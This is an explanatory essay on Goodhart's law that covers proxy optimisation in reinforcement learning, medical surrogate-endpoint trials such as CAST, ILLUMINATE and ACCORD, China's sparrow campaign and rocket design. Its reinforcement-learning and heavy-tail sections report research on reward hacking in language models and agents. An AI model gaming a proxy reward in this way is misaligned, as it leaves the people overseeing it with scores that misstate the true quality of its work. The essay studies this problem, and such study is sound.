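Working factories don't start from random settings, because people usually agree to any change that improves one thing and harms nothing else. After a while only trade-offs are left, and the sales department argues with quality control about whether to make more nails or better ones. The factory is then on its Pareto frontier, meaning that nobody can improve one thing that matters without making another worse. From there, raising the nail count means making the nails smaller or weaker.

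A push for quantity doesn't necessarily harm the goal at once, as Wentworth himself says. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism may be on the frontier and still make too few nails, so a push for quantity would help it. The push does harm from the start only if the factory already favours quantity too much.

He offers no data for the claim that most real systems are on their frontier. The claim seems plausible for quantities that someone inside the organisation tracks and defends. It is less plausible for side effects that nobody measures, because easy improvements there can go unnoticed for years.

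A commenter on the essay suggested a numerical version. The goal is x + y, but only x can be measured, and x and y must satisfy x² + y² = 2. The best point is x = y = 1, where the goal is 2. Maximising x gives x = √2 and y = 0, where the goal is about 1.41.

A reply proposed allowing every point with x² + y² ≤ 2, so that the options fill a disc. If only points on the circle are allowed, it is hard to see why anyone would have chosen x as a proxy. Inside the disc, someone can raise x without changing y, which always raises the goal. If x and y can't be negative and the observed cases are spread evenly, x correlates with the goal at 0.59 over the filled quarter-disc but only 0.20 along its curved edge. People learn to trust the proxy in the interior, then face trade-offs between x and y when they reach the boundary.

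Start at x = 0, y = 0.5. As x increases, the goal climbs from 0.5 to 1.82, where the path meets the edge. From there x can rise only if y falls, and the goal sinks to 1.41. A system that starts on the edge skips the climb, and the result depends on where it starts:

| Starting point on the edge | Goal at the start | Goal after raising x by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.6, y = 1.28 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
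| x = 1.2, y = 0.75 | 1.95 | 1.86 |

In the middle row, the system is at its best point, where H is flat. Any push does harm, but a small one does very little. Raising x by 0.1 lowers H by about 0.01, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the push. In the bottom row, the same push lowers H by about 0.09.

### Is this causal Goodhart or something else?

Under Garrabrant's test, the failure for a single disc is extremal, as it was for Neth's resource limit, because selection alone produces the loss. The Pareto frontier is therefore a rival explanation of why a small push can do harm.

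The verdict changes if the evidence for the proxy comes from comparing systems with different resources. Take three factories whose limits on x² + y² are 5, 20 and 45. Each already favours the measured quantity, with x twice as large as y:

- The small factory has x = 2 and y = 1, so its goal is 3.
- The middle factory has x = 4 and y = 2, so its goal is 6.
- The large factory has x = 6 and y = 3, so its goal is 9.

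Across factories, each additional unit of x goes with 1.5 more units of the goal, so an investor who buys the factory with the highest x gets the best one. But if the manager of the middle factory raises x from 4 to 4.1, the limit forces y down to 1.79, and the goal falls from 6 to 5.89. Extrapolating from the comparison between factories would give 6.15, which an untouched factory with x = 4.1 and the same habits would reach. The action caused the failure, so this is causal Goodhart. The shops example has the same structure, with nearby custom in place of the factory's resources.

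So the frontier can explain why the interventional slope is negative, and the differences between factories explain why nobody saw it in the data. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes this kind of surprise as coming from an action whose effects also flow through "invisible side channels" missing from the agent's causal diagram. In the factory, the side channel is the steel and labour that the manager takes away from y.

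### Reinforcement learning, where the first steps usually help

Most of the mathematical results that seem to support the usual account, in which moderate pressure is safe, exclude by assumption the effect that would make the first unit of pressure harmful.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. For each world they drew a true reward at random, made ten proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, and optimised each proxy under rising pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward was below its peak once the proxy was fully maximised. That figure would include any cases where the true reward fell from the start, but they argue that optimising a proxy reasonably close to the true reward will almost always raise the true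 reward at first.

We can describe an agent's behaviour by a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which behaviour can move. The achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces. An agent that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, the true reward must rise on this stretch. When the path hits a face it bends, possibly towards behaviour that the true reward penalises. The disc is a two-dimensional case of this.

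The condition on the angle is equivalent to a condition on the slope of H. A step in the proxy's direction changes the true reward in proportion to the cosine of the angle, which is 0.5 at 60° and −0.5 at 120°. The theorem therefore covers only cases where the first unit helps. In the shops, the manager can change only the number of staff, and raising the proxy this way lowers the goal, so the angle is 180°. Data from untouched shops would instead suggest an angle of about 63°, whose cosine equals the correlation of 0.45.

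The experiments also keep the rules of each world and the reward for a given action fixed during training, so the agent can't alter what its behaviour is worth. An agent that starts by acting at random also starts well inside the solid, whereas a factory on its frontier starts at the edge.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods such as best-of-n sampling and lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stricter: it can improve steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or decline immediately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that an imperfect proxy need not produce any particular one of these patterns. A proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm.

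An immediate decline under selection is not evidence of a causal failure, though, because it happens when a higher proxy already goes with a worse outcome among cases where no one has intervened. A regulator with good data could have noticed that pattern. The shops are harder to diagnose because selection helps there, and the harm comes only from hiring.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy brings catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Yet however little information people can convey, some proxy exists with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the present state of affairs. This supports limiting an agent's capability when a suitable proxy is available, but it doesn't guarantee that a weak agent will help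 with whatever proxy it is given.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Random error can also turn a useful proxy into a useless one. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa consider a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent error. They study how the average goal value among the cases selected changes as the cut-off on the proxy rises.

Whether stricter selection on a proxy does harm depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Normally distributed errors have light tails. Of the errors more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 are more than 5 above it. An extreme proxy value then usually combines a high goal value with a large positive error, so stricter selection keeps raising the average goal value. Huge errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, and if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, an extreme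 proxy value is almost all error. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value first rises, then falls back to its level without selection.

In this model, the cases that pass the cut-off are at least as good on average as the whole group, because a case with a better goal value needs less luck to pass. Heavy tails can therefore remove all the benefit of selection, but they can't make selection worse than a random choice if the error is independent of the goal.

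When a proxy's errors are not independent of the true value, stricter selection can make results worse. Suppose half of all plans have a true value of +1, which reviewers judge exactly. The other half have a true value of −1, and reviewers overrate or underrate them by 10 with equal chance. The reviewers are right on average about both kinds. Keeping every plan with a score above 0 gives an average true value of +0.33, against 0 for all plans. Keeping only scores above 5 leaves only bad plans. Moderate selection does best here, and the harm from stricter selection occurs without any intervention.

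El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same kind of model and find that "moderate" may mean very little pressure. They take a goal between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of an error falls only as a power of its size. For a case with goal g that passes a high cut-off m, the average proxy value is

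m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

where β sets how fast large errors die out. With β = 3.5 and a cut-off of 3, cases with a goal of 0 average 5 on the proxy, and cases with a goal of 1 average 4.33. Among the top cases, the worse ones have the higher scores, because they needed larger errors to get there.

One suggested rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about half of all cases. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule uses an approximation that holds for small errors, so the figure for 0.9 is imprecise. Still, a regulator who saw a strong proxy fail under mild selection could easily conclude that acting on the proxy had broken its link to the goal, when the cause was a heavy tail.

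Both papers model optimisation as selection, which rules out a causal effect from the start. Thomas and Kwa say that, in practice, optimisation isn't simply selection and goal and error won't be independent. A commenter on their post added that causation and correlation differ here too. If people rate research partly by where it comes from, and a machine can't change where its work comes from, good research won't be enough to earn it a high rating.

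*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows the goal and the error to depend on each other. It finds that when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps growing as the cut-off m rises. The growth rate is the observational slope, which is correct for an investor who buys shops with ever more staff. A manager who hires staff needs the causal effect instead, and dropping the independence assumption doesn't recover it.

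El-Mhamdi and Hoang include one simulation with a causal effect. An algorithm recommends 100 items to a user, whose preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The designers choose the algorithm's step size, which is how far it moves after each answer, using a test that underestimates the drift. By the hundredth item, past content makes up two-thirds of the user's preference in the test and 95 per cent in reality. Over 100,000 step sizes, test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the step size with the best test score, 0.19, gave a true satisfaction of 986, against 56,539 for a step size of 0.31. The designers only selected a step size, but the error they selected for came from the algorithm's effect on the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang concede that their theorems don't cover algorithms that change their surroundings in this way, because goal and error are then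 probably not independent.

The size of a push also depends on how we measure it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study language models trained with a penalty on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the original's. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can bring as much true benefit as desired, but if they are heavy-tailed, some models score arbitrarily high on the proxy while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they warn that future ones may differ.

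### What stopping early can do

If the goal rises before it falls, the regulator wants to stop at the peak but cannot see the goal. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its initial rate.

We can try the rule on the disc, where the proxy's direction is along x and the goal's is halfway between x and y. The angle θ between them is 45°, so sin θ is 0.71. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1.3, the path runs straight to the edge and then follows it. The gain in x slows as the path curves, and the rule stops the path at x = y = 1, where the goal peaks. If the regulator believes the angle is at most 20°, the rule stops too late and the goal ends at 1.81. With a more cautious limit of 60°, the rule stops too soon and the goal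 ends at 1.93.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward when the limit was correct. But it also stopped training so early that agents lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. If the limit is too small, the rule may do no better than ordinary training.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from how the proxy was learned, or from expensive direct checks of the true reward. In the shop example, a limit based on observed correlations would be badly wrong, because the manager could start hiring without exceeding it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how to pick a stopping point when nobody knows the goal.

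*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes deciding when more best-of-n sampling stops helping by measuring how quality varies with score rank in a set of answers whose true quality is known. This check suits selection from a fixed pool, but on the company's shops it would show profit rising with staff at every rank, so the manager would see no reason to stop adding staff.

A small trial is more useful, because it measures H directly. The manager could add staff in some randomly chosen shops and compare their profits with those of the rest. But adding fewer staff, which limits the damage, also makes the damage harder to detect. Profits vary between shops with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Adding 2 employees lowers profit by 1, and with around 20 shops in each group, that loss would be twice its standard error. Adding 0.2 employees, say one day a week, lowers profit by 0.1, and each group would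 need around 2,000 shops for that loss to be twice its standard error.

Delay makes this worse. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* warns that perverse effects may become obvious only after a long time. If a subsidy covers the new employees' wages for six months, a manager who reviews the scheme in the third month will see no loss and may extend it to every shop. The same post argues that choosing actions with a small predicted impact doesn't solve the problem, because the prediction comes from the causal model that left out the harmful path.

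## Measured cases in medicine and ecology

Medical researchers have run many trials of the kind the shop manager needed. Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or clinical measure such as cholesterol or blood pressure that is used in place of survival or health. A drug can change a surrogate within weeks, whereas deaths may take years to accumulate.

In three large randomised trials, CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD, treatment moved the surrogate in the direction doctors wanted, but more patients died. This happened without extreme surrogate values or drug overdoses in any of the trials.

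### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die of heart disease, so drugs that suppress the beats looked like a way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. It enrolled people with at least six extra beats an hour whose heart attack had occurred between six days and two years earlier.

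Before the comparison began, doctors gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded, according to the trial record kept by the software company Veeva. Only the responders were then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, without knowing which they received. The trial therefore compared people in whom the drugs were known to improve the surrogate.

In the main comparison, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the treated patients (8.3 per cent) and 26 of those on placebo (3.5 per cent) had died, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Irregular heart rhythms killed 43 people in the treated group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent.

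If the extra beats and the deaths were linked only because heart damage caused both, suppressing the beats would not have changed the number of deaths. The excess deaths mean that the drugs must have caused deaths in some other way. The leading explanation is that they trigger fatal rhythms when part of the heart muscle is short of blood.

Two findings support this. Compared with placebo, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after non-Q-wave heart attacks, but only by 1.7 after Q-wave attacks. Non-Q-wave attacks usually leave more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply, and *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* takes the difference as a sign that the drugs interact with poor blood supply and not with scars. The second finding, reviewed in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, comes from dogs. Flecainide provoked dangerous rhythms in dogs with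 a blocked artery at concentrations within the normal treatment range for people, but it took about twenty times as much to do so in dogs whose heart attack had healed.

The trial makes it almost certain that the drugs caused the extra deaths. The role of blood supply is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from a subgroup comparison and animal studies. A third drug, moricizine, also did harm. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not.

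### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, tend to have less heart disease. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL, the "bad" kind. The review *Unravelling HDL* recounts that people with gene variants that weaken CETP had higher HDL and fewer cardiovascular problems. This was better evidence than an ordinary correlation, because people don't choose their genes. But the same variants also lowered LDL, so they could not show that the extra HDL was responsible.

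The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that blocks CETP, in 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking torcetrapib. After a year, average HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72 per cent, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, and LDL had fallen by 25 per cent.

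Pink Sheet (2006) reported that a monthly safety review on 1 December 2006 found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the other patients. Pfizer ended the trial the next day. In the full analysis, the risk of death was 58 per cent higher with torcetrapib (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 119 per cent), and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25 per cent higher.

The added risk for an individual patient was small. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports an increase of 0.4 percentage points in the risk of death over a median of 550 days. In a trial a tenth the size, there would have been about 8 deaths with the drug and 5 without it, too small a difference to distinguish from chance, but the rise in HDL would have been obvious.

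Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Rader (2007) judged in an editorial that these changes probably contributed to the cardiovascular harm. The changes don't come from blocking CETP, because the drug also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* reports the rat result but suggests that such side effects are unlikely to explain the failure. It estimates that the fall in LDL should have cut deaths by 25 per cent and the rise in HDL by another 75 per cent. For deaths to rise by 25 per cent instead, the side effects would have had to add 125 per cent, which seems far too much.

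The side effects can only have cancelled out a large benefit if raising HDL saves lives, and later trials suggest that it doesn't. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, tested evacetrapib, another CETP blocker that improved cholesterol readings. After a median of 26 months, 12.9 per cent of patients on the drug had had a cardiovascular event, against 12.8 per cent on placebo. A third CETP blocker, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure, but it did not reduce cardiovascular deaths either.

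In ILLUMINATE, therefore, the higher HDL probably brought little or no benefit and torcetrapib did harm by another path. Results from several drugs now support the lack of benefit, but the separate harm is still an informed guess about one drug. Evacetrapib's neutral result supports that guess by making it less likely that blocking CETP caused the deaths.

### Intensive lowering of blood sugar

HbA1c is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has sugar attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to a nearly normal level would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It recruited 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes at 77 sites in the United States and Canada. All had an HbA1c of 7.5 per cent or more and either had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it.

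In a randomized trial of blood sugar control, doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 per cent in half the patients and 7.0 to 7.9 per cent in the other half. The groups reached 6.4 and 7.5 per cent. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the investigators ended intensive treatment after about three and a half years, when 257 patients in that group had died (roughly 5 per cent), compared with 203 in the other (roughly 4 per cent). Non-fatal heart events became less common with intensive treatment, so lower HbA1c correctly predicted that benefit but was misleading about survival, the more important outcome.

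The cause is harder to find than in the drug trials because ACCORD tested a target, and doctors could combine several drugs to reach it. Intensive treatment brought more weight gain and more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, and many suspect that these episodes caused the deaths. But *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* points out that the episodes may only have shown which patients were already frail. According to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, later analyses of ACCORD linked death to other factors, including a high HbA1c at the start and symptoms of nerve damage.

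Two other trials, ADVANCE and VADT, compared intensive and standard treatment in similar patients. The death and HbA1c figures below come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| HbA1c at the start (%) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| HbA1c at the end, intensive v standard (%) | 6.4 v 7.5 | 6.4 v 7.0 | 6.9 v 8.4 |
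| Patients with severe low blood sugar, intensive v standard (%) | 10.5 v 3.5 | 2.7 v 1.5 | 21.2 v 9.9 |
| Change in deaths from any cause | +22% | −7% (not significant) | +6.5% (not significant) |

ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c as ACCORD, 6.4 per cent, with no sign of extra deaths, so that level is not deadly in itself. The harm in ACCORD more likely came from how doctors lowered HbA1c or from whom they treated, though its mechanism is the least certain of the three trials. ADVANCE's patients started with a lower HbA1c and needed a smaller reduction. Low blood sugar could explain the difference between these two trials but not the result of VADT, which had the most episodes and no clear rise in deaths. However, VADT was too small to settle the matter. ACCORD's result was also only moderately strong, with a P value of 0.04, and trials that stop early because of a difference tend to exaggerate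 it.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named results like these the "surrogate paradox", in which treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but treatment still worsens the outcome. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that pass the formal tests statisticians had proposed.

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources: a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, confounding between the surrogate and the outcome, and a mismatch between the people whose surrogate the treatment changes and the people whose outcome the surrogate affects.

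A surrogate misses a drug's direct effects on survival, meaning those that don't act through the surrogate. Suppose a drug raises a surrogate by 2 units and each unit adds 3 months of life, but the drug also damages the kidneys, which shortens life by 8 months. The patient loses 2 months overall. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that it matters whether the damage grows with the change in the surrogate. If the kidney damage always shortens life by 8 months, a drug that raises the surrogate by 4 units adds 12 − 8 = 4 months, so bigger improvements in the surrogate still mean longer lives. If the damage shortens life by 4 months for each unit, every further unit leaves the patient with 1 month less.

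Confounding means that the surrogate and the outcome share a cause, as a barometer reading and the weather do. It appears to explain at least part of HDL's good reputation.

The effects can also fall on different people. Suppose half of all patients belong to group A and half to group B, and the treatment affects survival only through the surrogate:

| | Effect of treatment on the surrogate (units) | Effect of one unit of the surrogate on survival (months) | Effect of treatment on survival (months) |
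|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The treatment raises the surrogate by 1 unit on average, and raising the surrogate by 1 unit adds 1 month of life on average. Perfect experiments would confirm both causal effects. Yet the treatment shortens life by 1 month on average, because it raises the surrogate in people who don't benefit from a higher level and lowers it in people who do.

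Multiplying the two averages gives the wrong answer because it leaves out how the effects vary together. If a is the effect of treatment on the surrogate and b the effect of the surrogate on survival,

E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b) = 1 × 1 − 2 = −1

Ju and Geng (2010) point out in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* that a treatment can have a positive average effect on a surrogate, and the surrogate a positive average effect on the outcome, while the treatment's average effect on the outcome is negative. This can happen when an unobserved factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Here the factor is the group a patient belongs to. ACCORD may contain a mild version of this. *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* reports that intensive treatment did more for patients who had no earlier cardiovascular disease or who started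 with an HbA1c below 8 per cent.

VanderWeele turned the three sources into questions to ask about any surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might confounding explain why the surrogate is associated with the outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? If the answer to all three is "probably not", doctors can trust the surrogate more. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends asking these questions in addition to running statistical tests. Researchers can check some other conditions against data, such as those in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), but the three questions mostly call for medical judgement.

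Before CAST began, there was already reason to think flecainide might affect patients by other routes. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. That concern was one reason for running the trial.

### The campaign against sparrows

Manheim's example of removing an animal that eats both crops and pests refers to China's Four Pests Campaign. Farmers had complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows ate grain, and in 1958 the government began a nationwide campaign to exterminate them, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. People destroyed nests, shot sparrows, and banged pots to keep the rest flying until they dropped from exhaustion. The goal was a larger harvest, and officials measured progress by the number of dead sparrows. Their reports totaled about two billion.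 VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) explains that researchers doubt this figure because local officials had reasons to inflate it.

Adult sparrows eat grain, but they feed their young largely on insects, including ones that destroy crops. Biologists pointed this out at the time. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited Frederick the Great, who tried to rid Prussia of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. In 1960, after insects had spread widely, Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. By then, China was in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961.

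Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, tried to measure how much of this the sparrow campaign caused. Nobody had counted sparrows before 1958, so they estimated how well each county suited the birds from modern sightings, climate and soil. They took harvest figures from local histories, compiled decades later under less political pressure than the official statistics. The sample covers 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965.

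The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in output rather than levels. In the half of counties less suited to sparrows, average rice output fell from about 60,400 tonnes a year before the campaign to 52,800 in 1958–1961, a drop of 7,600. In the better-suited half, it fell from 55,800 to 41,500, a drop of 14,300. Subtracting the first drop from the second removes anything that affected both halves equally and leaves an extra loss of about 6,700 tonnes in the better-suited half. Adjusting for each county and each year raises the estimate to 8,130 tonnes.

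The study's main figures use the suitability score itself. Where the score was one standard deviation higher, rice output fell by an additional 5.3 per cent of its average and wheat by an additional 8.7 per cent. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not show the same loss. Nationwide, Frank and colleagues attribute 23.2 million tonnes of lost rice and 3.8 million tonnes of lost wheat to the campaign, about a fifth of the output lost during the famine. They also attribute 1.95 million deaths to the campaign, or 6.5 per cent of famine deaths.

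Both the lost crops and the government's grain collection contributed to the deaths. The central government still trusted the broken proxy and expected fewer sparrows to mean more grain, so in 1960 it made the counties best suited to sparrows hand over more, just as their harvests were falling. That year, a deputy premier was still claiming that the campaign had helped crops grow. Frank and colleagues think it unlikely that killing sparrows would have caused so many deaths without these grain deliveries.

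The crop losses could also have come from the rest of the Great Leap Forward, the wider programme of forced economic change that began at the same time. If officials who killed more sparrows also pursued other harmful policies harder, the estimated effect of killing sparrows could include the effects of those policies. Across provinces, sparrow killings had little relation to steel production or political purges. They did correlate with communal dining, at 0.44, though three provinces account for most of that correlation. The crop losses remain when the analysis adjusts for these policies. No records of insect numbers exist, so the inference that fewer sparrows led to more pests relies on timing, the difference between crops and accounts from the period.

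The estimate for crops is firmer than the one for deaths. Deaths rose sharply in sparrow-friendly counties in 1960, but pooling 1958 to 1961 and using the suitability score itself gives an effect smaller than its standard error. Both national totals depend on the assumption that losses grow in proportion to suitability, so that a county with a score of zero lost nothing. If insects spread from one county to the next, even that county lost crops, and the totals are too low.

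The sparrow campaign differs from the medical trials in two ways. First, there is no sign that fewer sparrows had ever been associated with bigger harvests. Frank and colleagues found that suitability for sparrows had no relation to farm output before 1958, and people inferred the benefit from seeing the birds eat grain. Second, the campaign nearly wiped the sparrows out, whereas the trials tested ordinary doses. A smaller cull could also have done harm, as suggested by a simulation of predators and prey in which losing between 1 and 20 per cent of natural pest control raised crop damage by as much as 40 per cent. But that result depends heavily on the assumed numbers and is meant as an illustration.

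### How far the results carry over

CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD are famous because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often surrogates fail. Their warnings can also be applied too broadly. After CAST, guidelines advised against flecainide and related drugs for nearly every kind of structural heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation, because the trial had studied only people who had survived a heart attack. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that most of them had joined soon after the attack, and few had had a procedure to restore blood flow. If poor blood supply made the drugs deadly, other patients may face much less risk.

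LDL cholesterol has been a much more reliable proxy than HDL. Statins lower it and prevent heart attacks. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* points to good results from OSLER, ODYSSEY and IMPROVE-IT, which tested other kinds of drug. One of these drugs reduces the cholesterol absorbed from the gut, while others help the liver clear LDL from the blood. A single drug might succeed because of some unnoticed benefit, but drugs that work in such different ways are unlikely to all do so. Their shared success is good evidence that LDL helps cause heart disease.

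A drug that lowers LDL can still fail, as torcetrapib did despite cutting it by a quarter. Niacin lowers LDL and raises HDL, yet two large trials that added it to statins found no reduction in cardiovascular disease or deaths. A new drug that improves a well-tested surrogate is more likely to work, but the surrogate doesn't measure the drug's other effects.

A surrogate can also be sound for one goal and poor for another. In UKPDS, a British trial in people with newly diagnosed diabetes, strict blood sugar control reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. A doctor trying to protect a patient's sight therefore has good reason to lower HbA1c, but the ACCORD results give no reason to expect that lowering it close to normal will help an older patient with heart disease live longer.

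## Examples from physical design

In medicine and ecology, researchers usually had to infer the omitted path after the harm occurred. Engineers tend to know their systems better and can often write down the equation that went wrong, so it is easier to tell whether an action broke the link between a proxy and a goal or whether the link was always weaker than people thought.

### Four stages of a rocket project

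Suppose a team wants to send a crew to Mars and back. The goal is a safe trip, and the proxy is the amount of fuel saved. The work has four stages: direct calculation, simulated design, built tests and guided flight.

In direct calculation, the engineers solve simple equations. One of them gives the speed a rocket can gain by burning all its fuel:

Speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

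To gain 9 kilometres per second with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a rocket must weigh about 20 times (e³) as much full as empty, so fuel makes up about 95 per cent of its full weight. Solving this equation changes nothing in the world, so any failure at this stage comes from the equation itself, which leaves out gravity and air resistance.

The team then uses a computer to simulate thousands of shapes and routes and keeps the one that saves the most fuel, which is a form of selection. The chosen option may rank first partly because of errors in the simulation, which is a regressional failure, or it may lie in a region where the simulation is no longer accurate, which is an extremal one. The proxy may also miss part of the goal. A route that passes close to the Sun could save fuel but kill the crew, and a slim rocket could cut air resistance but have no room for people.

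Teams test real hardware largely to catch such errors. They fire rockets, often until they break, and use the results to correct the simulation. This is still close to selection, because a rocket that explodes on a test stand does not affect the next one tested. Causal failure becomes possible when a test leaves something behind that affects later tests.

Guided flight is different because the flight computer can't try out a position without going there, and it can't return to the launch pad to try again. Regressional and extremal failures are usually less of a worry because the computer only makes small adjustments to a route the team has already chosen, for example if the engines deliver only 98 per cent of the expected thrust. But every command changes the conditions for the next one.

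Suppose the computer steers by a gyroscope. When the engine swivels to turn the rocket, a long rocket also bends slightly, and the gyroscope registers the bend as part of the turn:

Reading = direction of the rocket + bend

While the engine points straight back, the rocket doesn't bend and the reading is accurate. Steering bends the rocket, so the computer then also reacts to bending it caused. If its corrections are badly timed, each one adds to the bending, and the rocket may eventually break. This is causal Goodhart because the reading was accurate until the computer acted on it.

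### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and it was about 8 °C colder that morning than at any previous shuttle launch.

The goal was the crew's safe return. One proxy was the shuttle's record of returning safely from all 24 earlier missions. That record was reasonable evidence about launches in mild weather, but very weak evidence about a launch near freezing.

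The decision to launch didn't change how rubber behaves in the cold. A booster at the same temperature would have been just as likely to leak if nobody had looked at the record. Under Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal Goodhart only if it disappears when the regulator just samples, so this one doesn't qualify. It would have been causal if, say, the same O-rings had flown on every mission and worn down a little each time, so that a longer record of success meant weaker seals.

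"Omission" describes this case better than extremal Goodhart does, because people relied on the record of 24 safe flights without allowing for temperature. The temperature was extreme, but extremal Goodhart concerns extreme values of the proxy, and the flight record was not extreme. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters did take the temperature into account and argued against launching.

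### Debris from tests and launches

Suppose a team tests rockets in orbit. Its goal is a design that works reliably in service, and its proxy is the share of test rockets that survive a year.

Faults destroy 2 per cent of rockets of the first design, so 98 per cent survive. The failed rockets break up and leave fragments in orbit. By the end of the tests, these fragments destroy another 3 per cent of rockets each year, which lowers the first design's survival rate to 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95 per cent. The original figure was accurate, but the tests made it out of date.

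The debris can also mislead the team about which design to choose. Suppose a second design has half as many faults, but the team tests it after the debris has built up. About 96 per cent of these rockets survive (0.99 × 0.97). If the team compares this with the first design's 98 per cent, it will reject the better design. This is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because the team's own tests changed the relationship between a design's survival rate and its faults.

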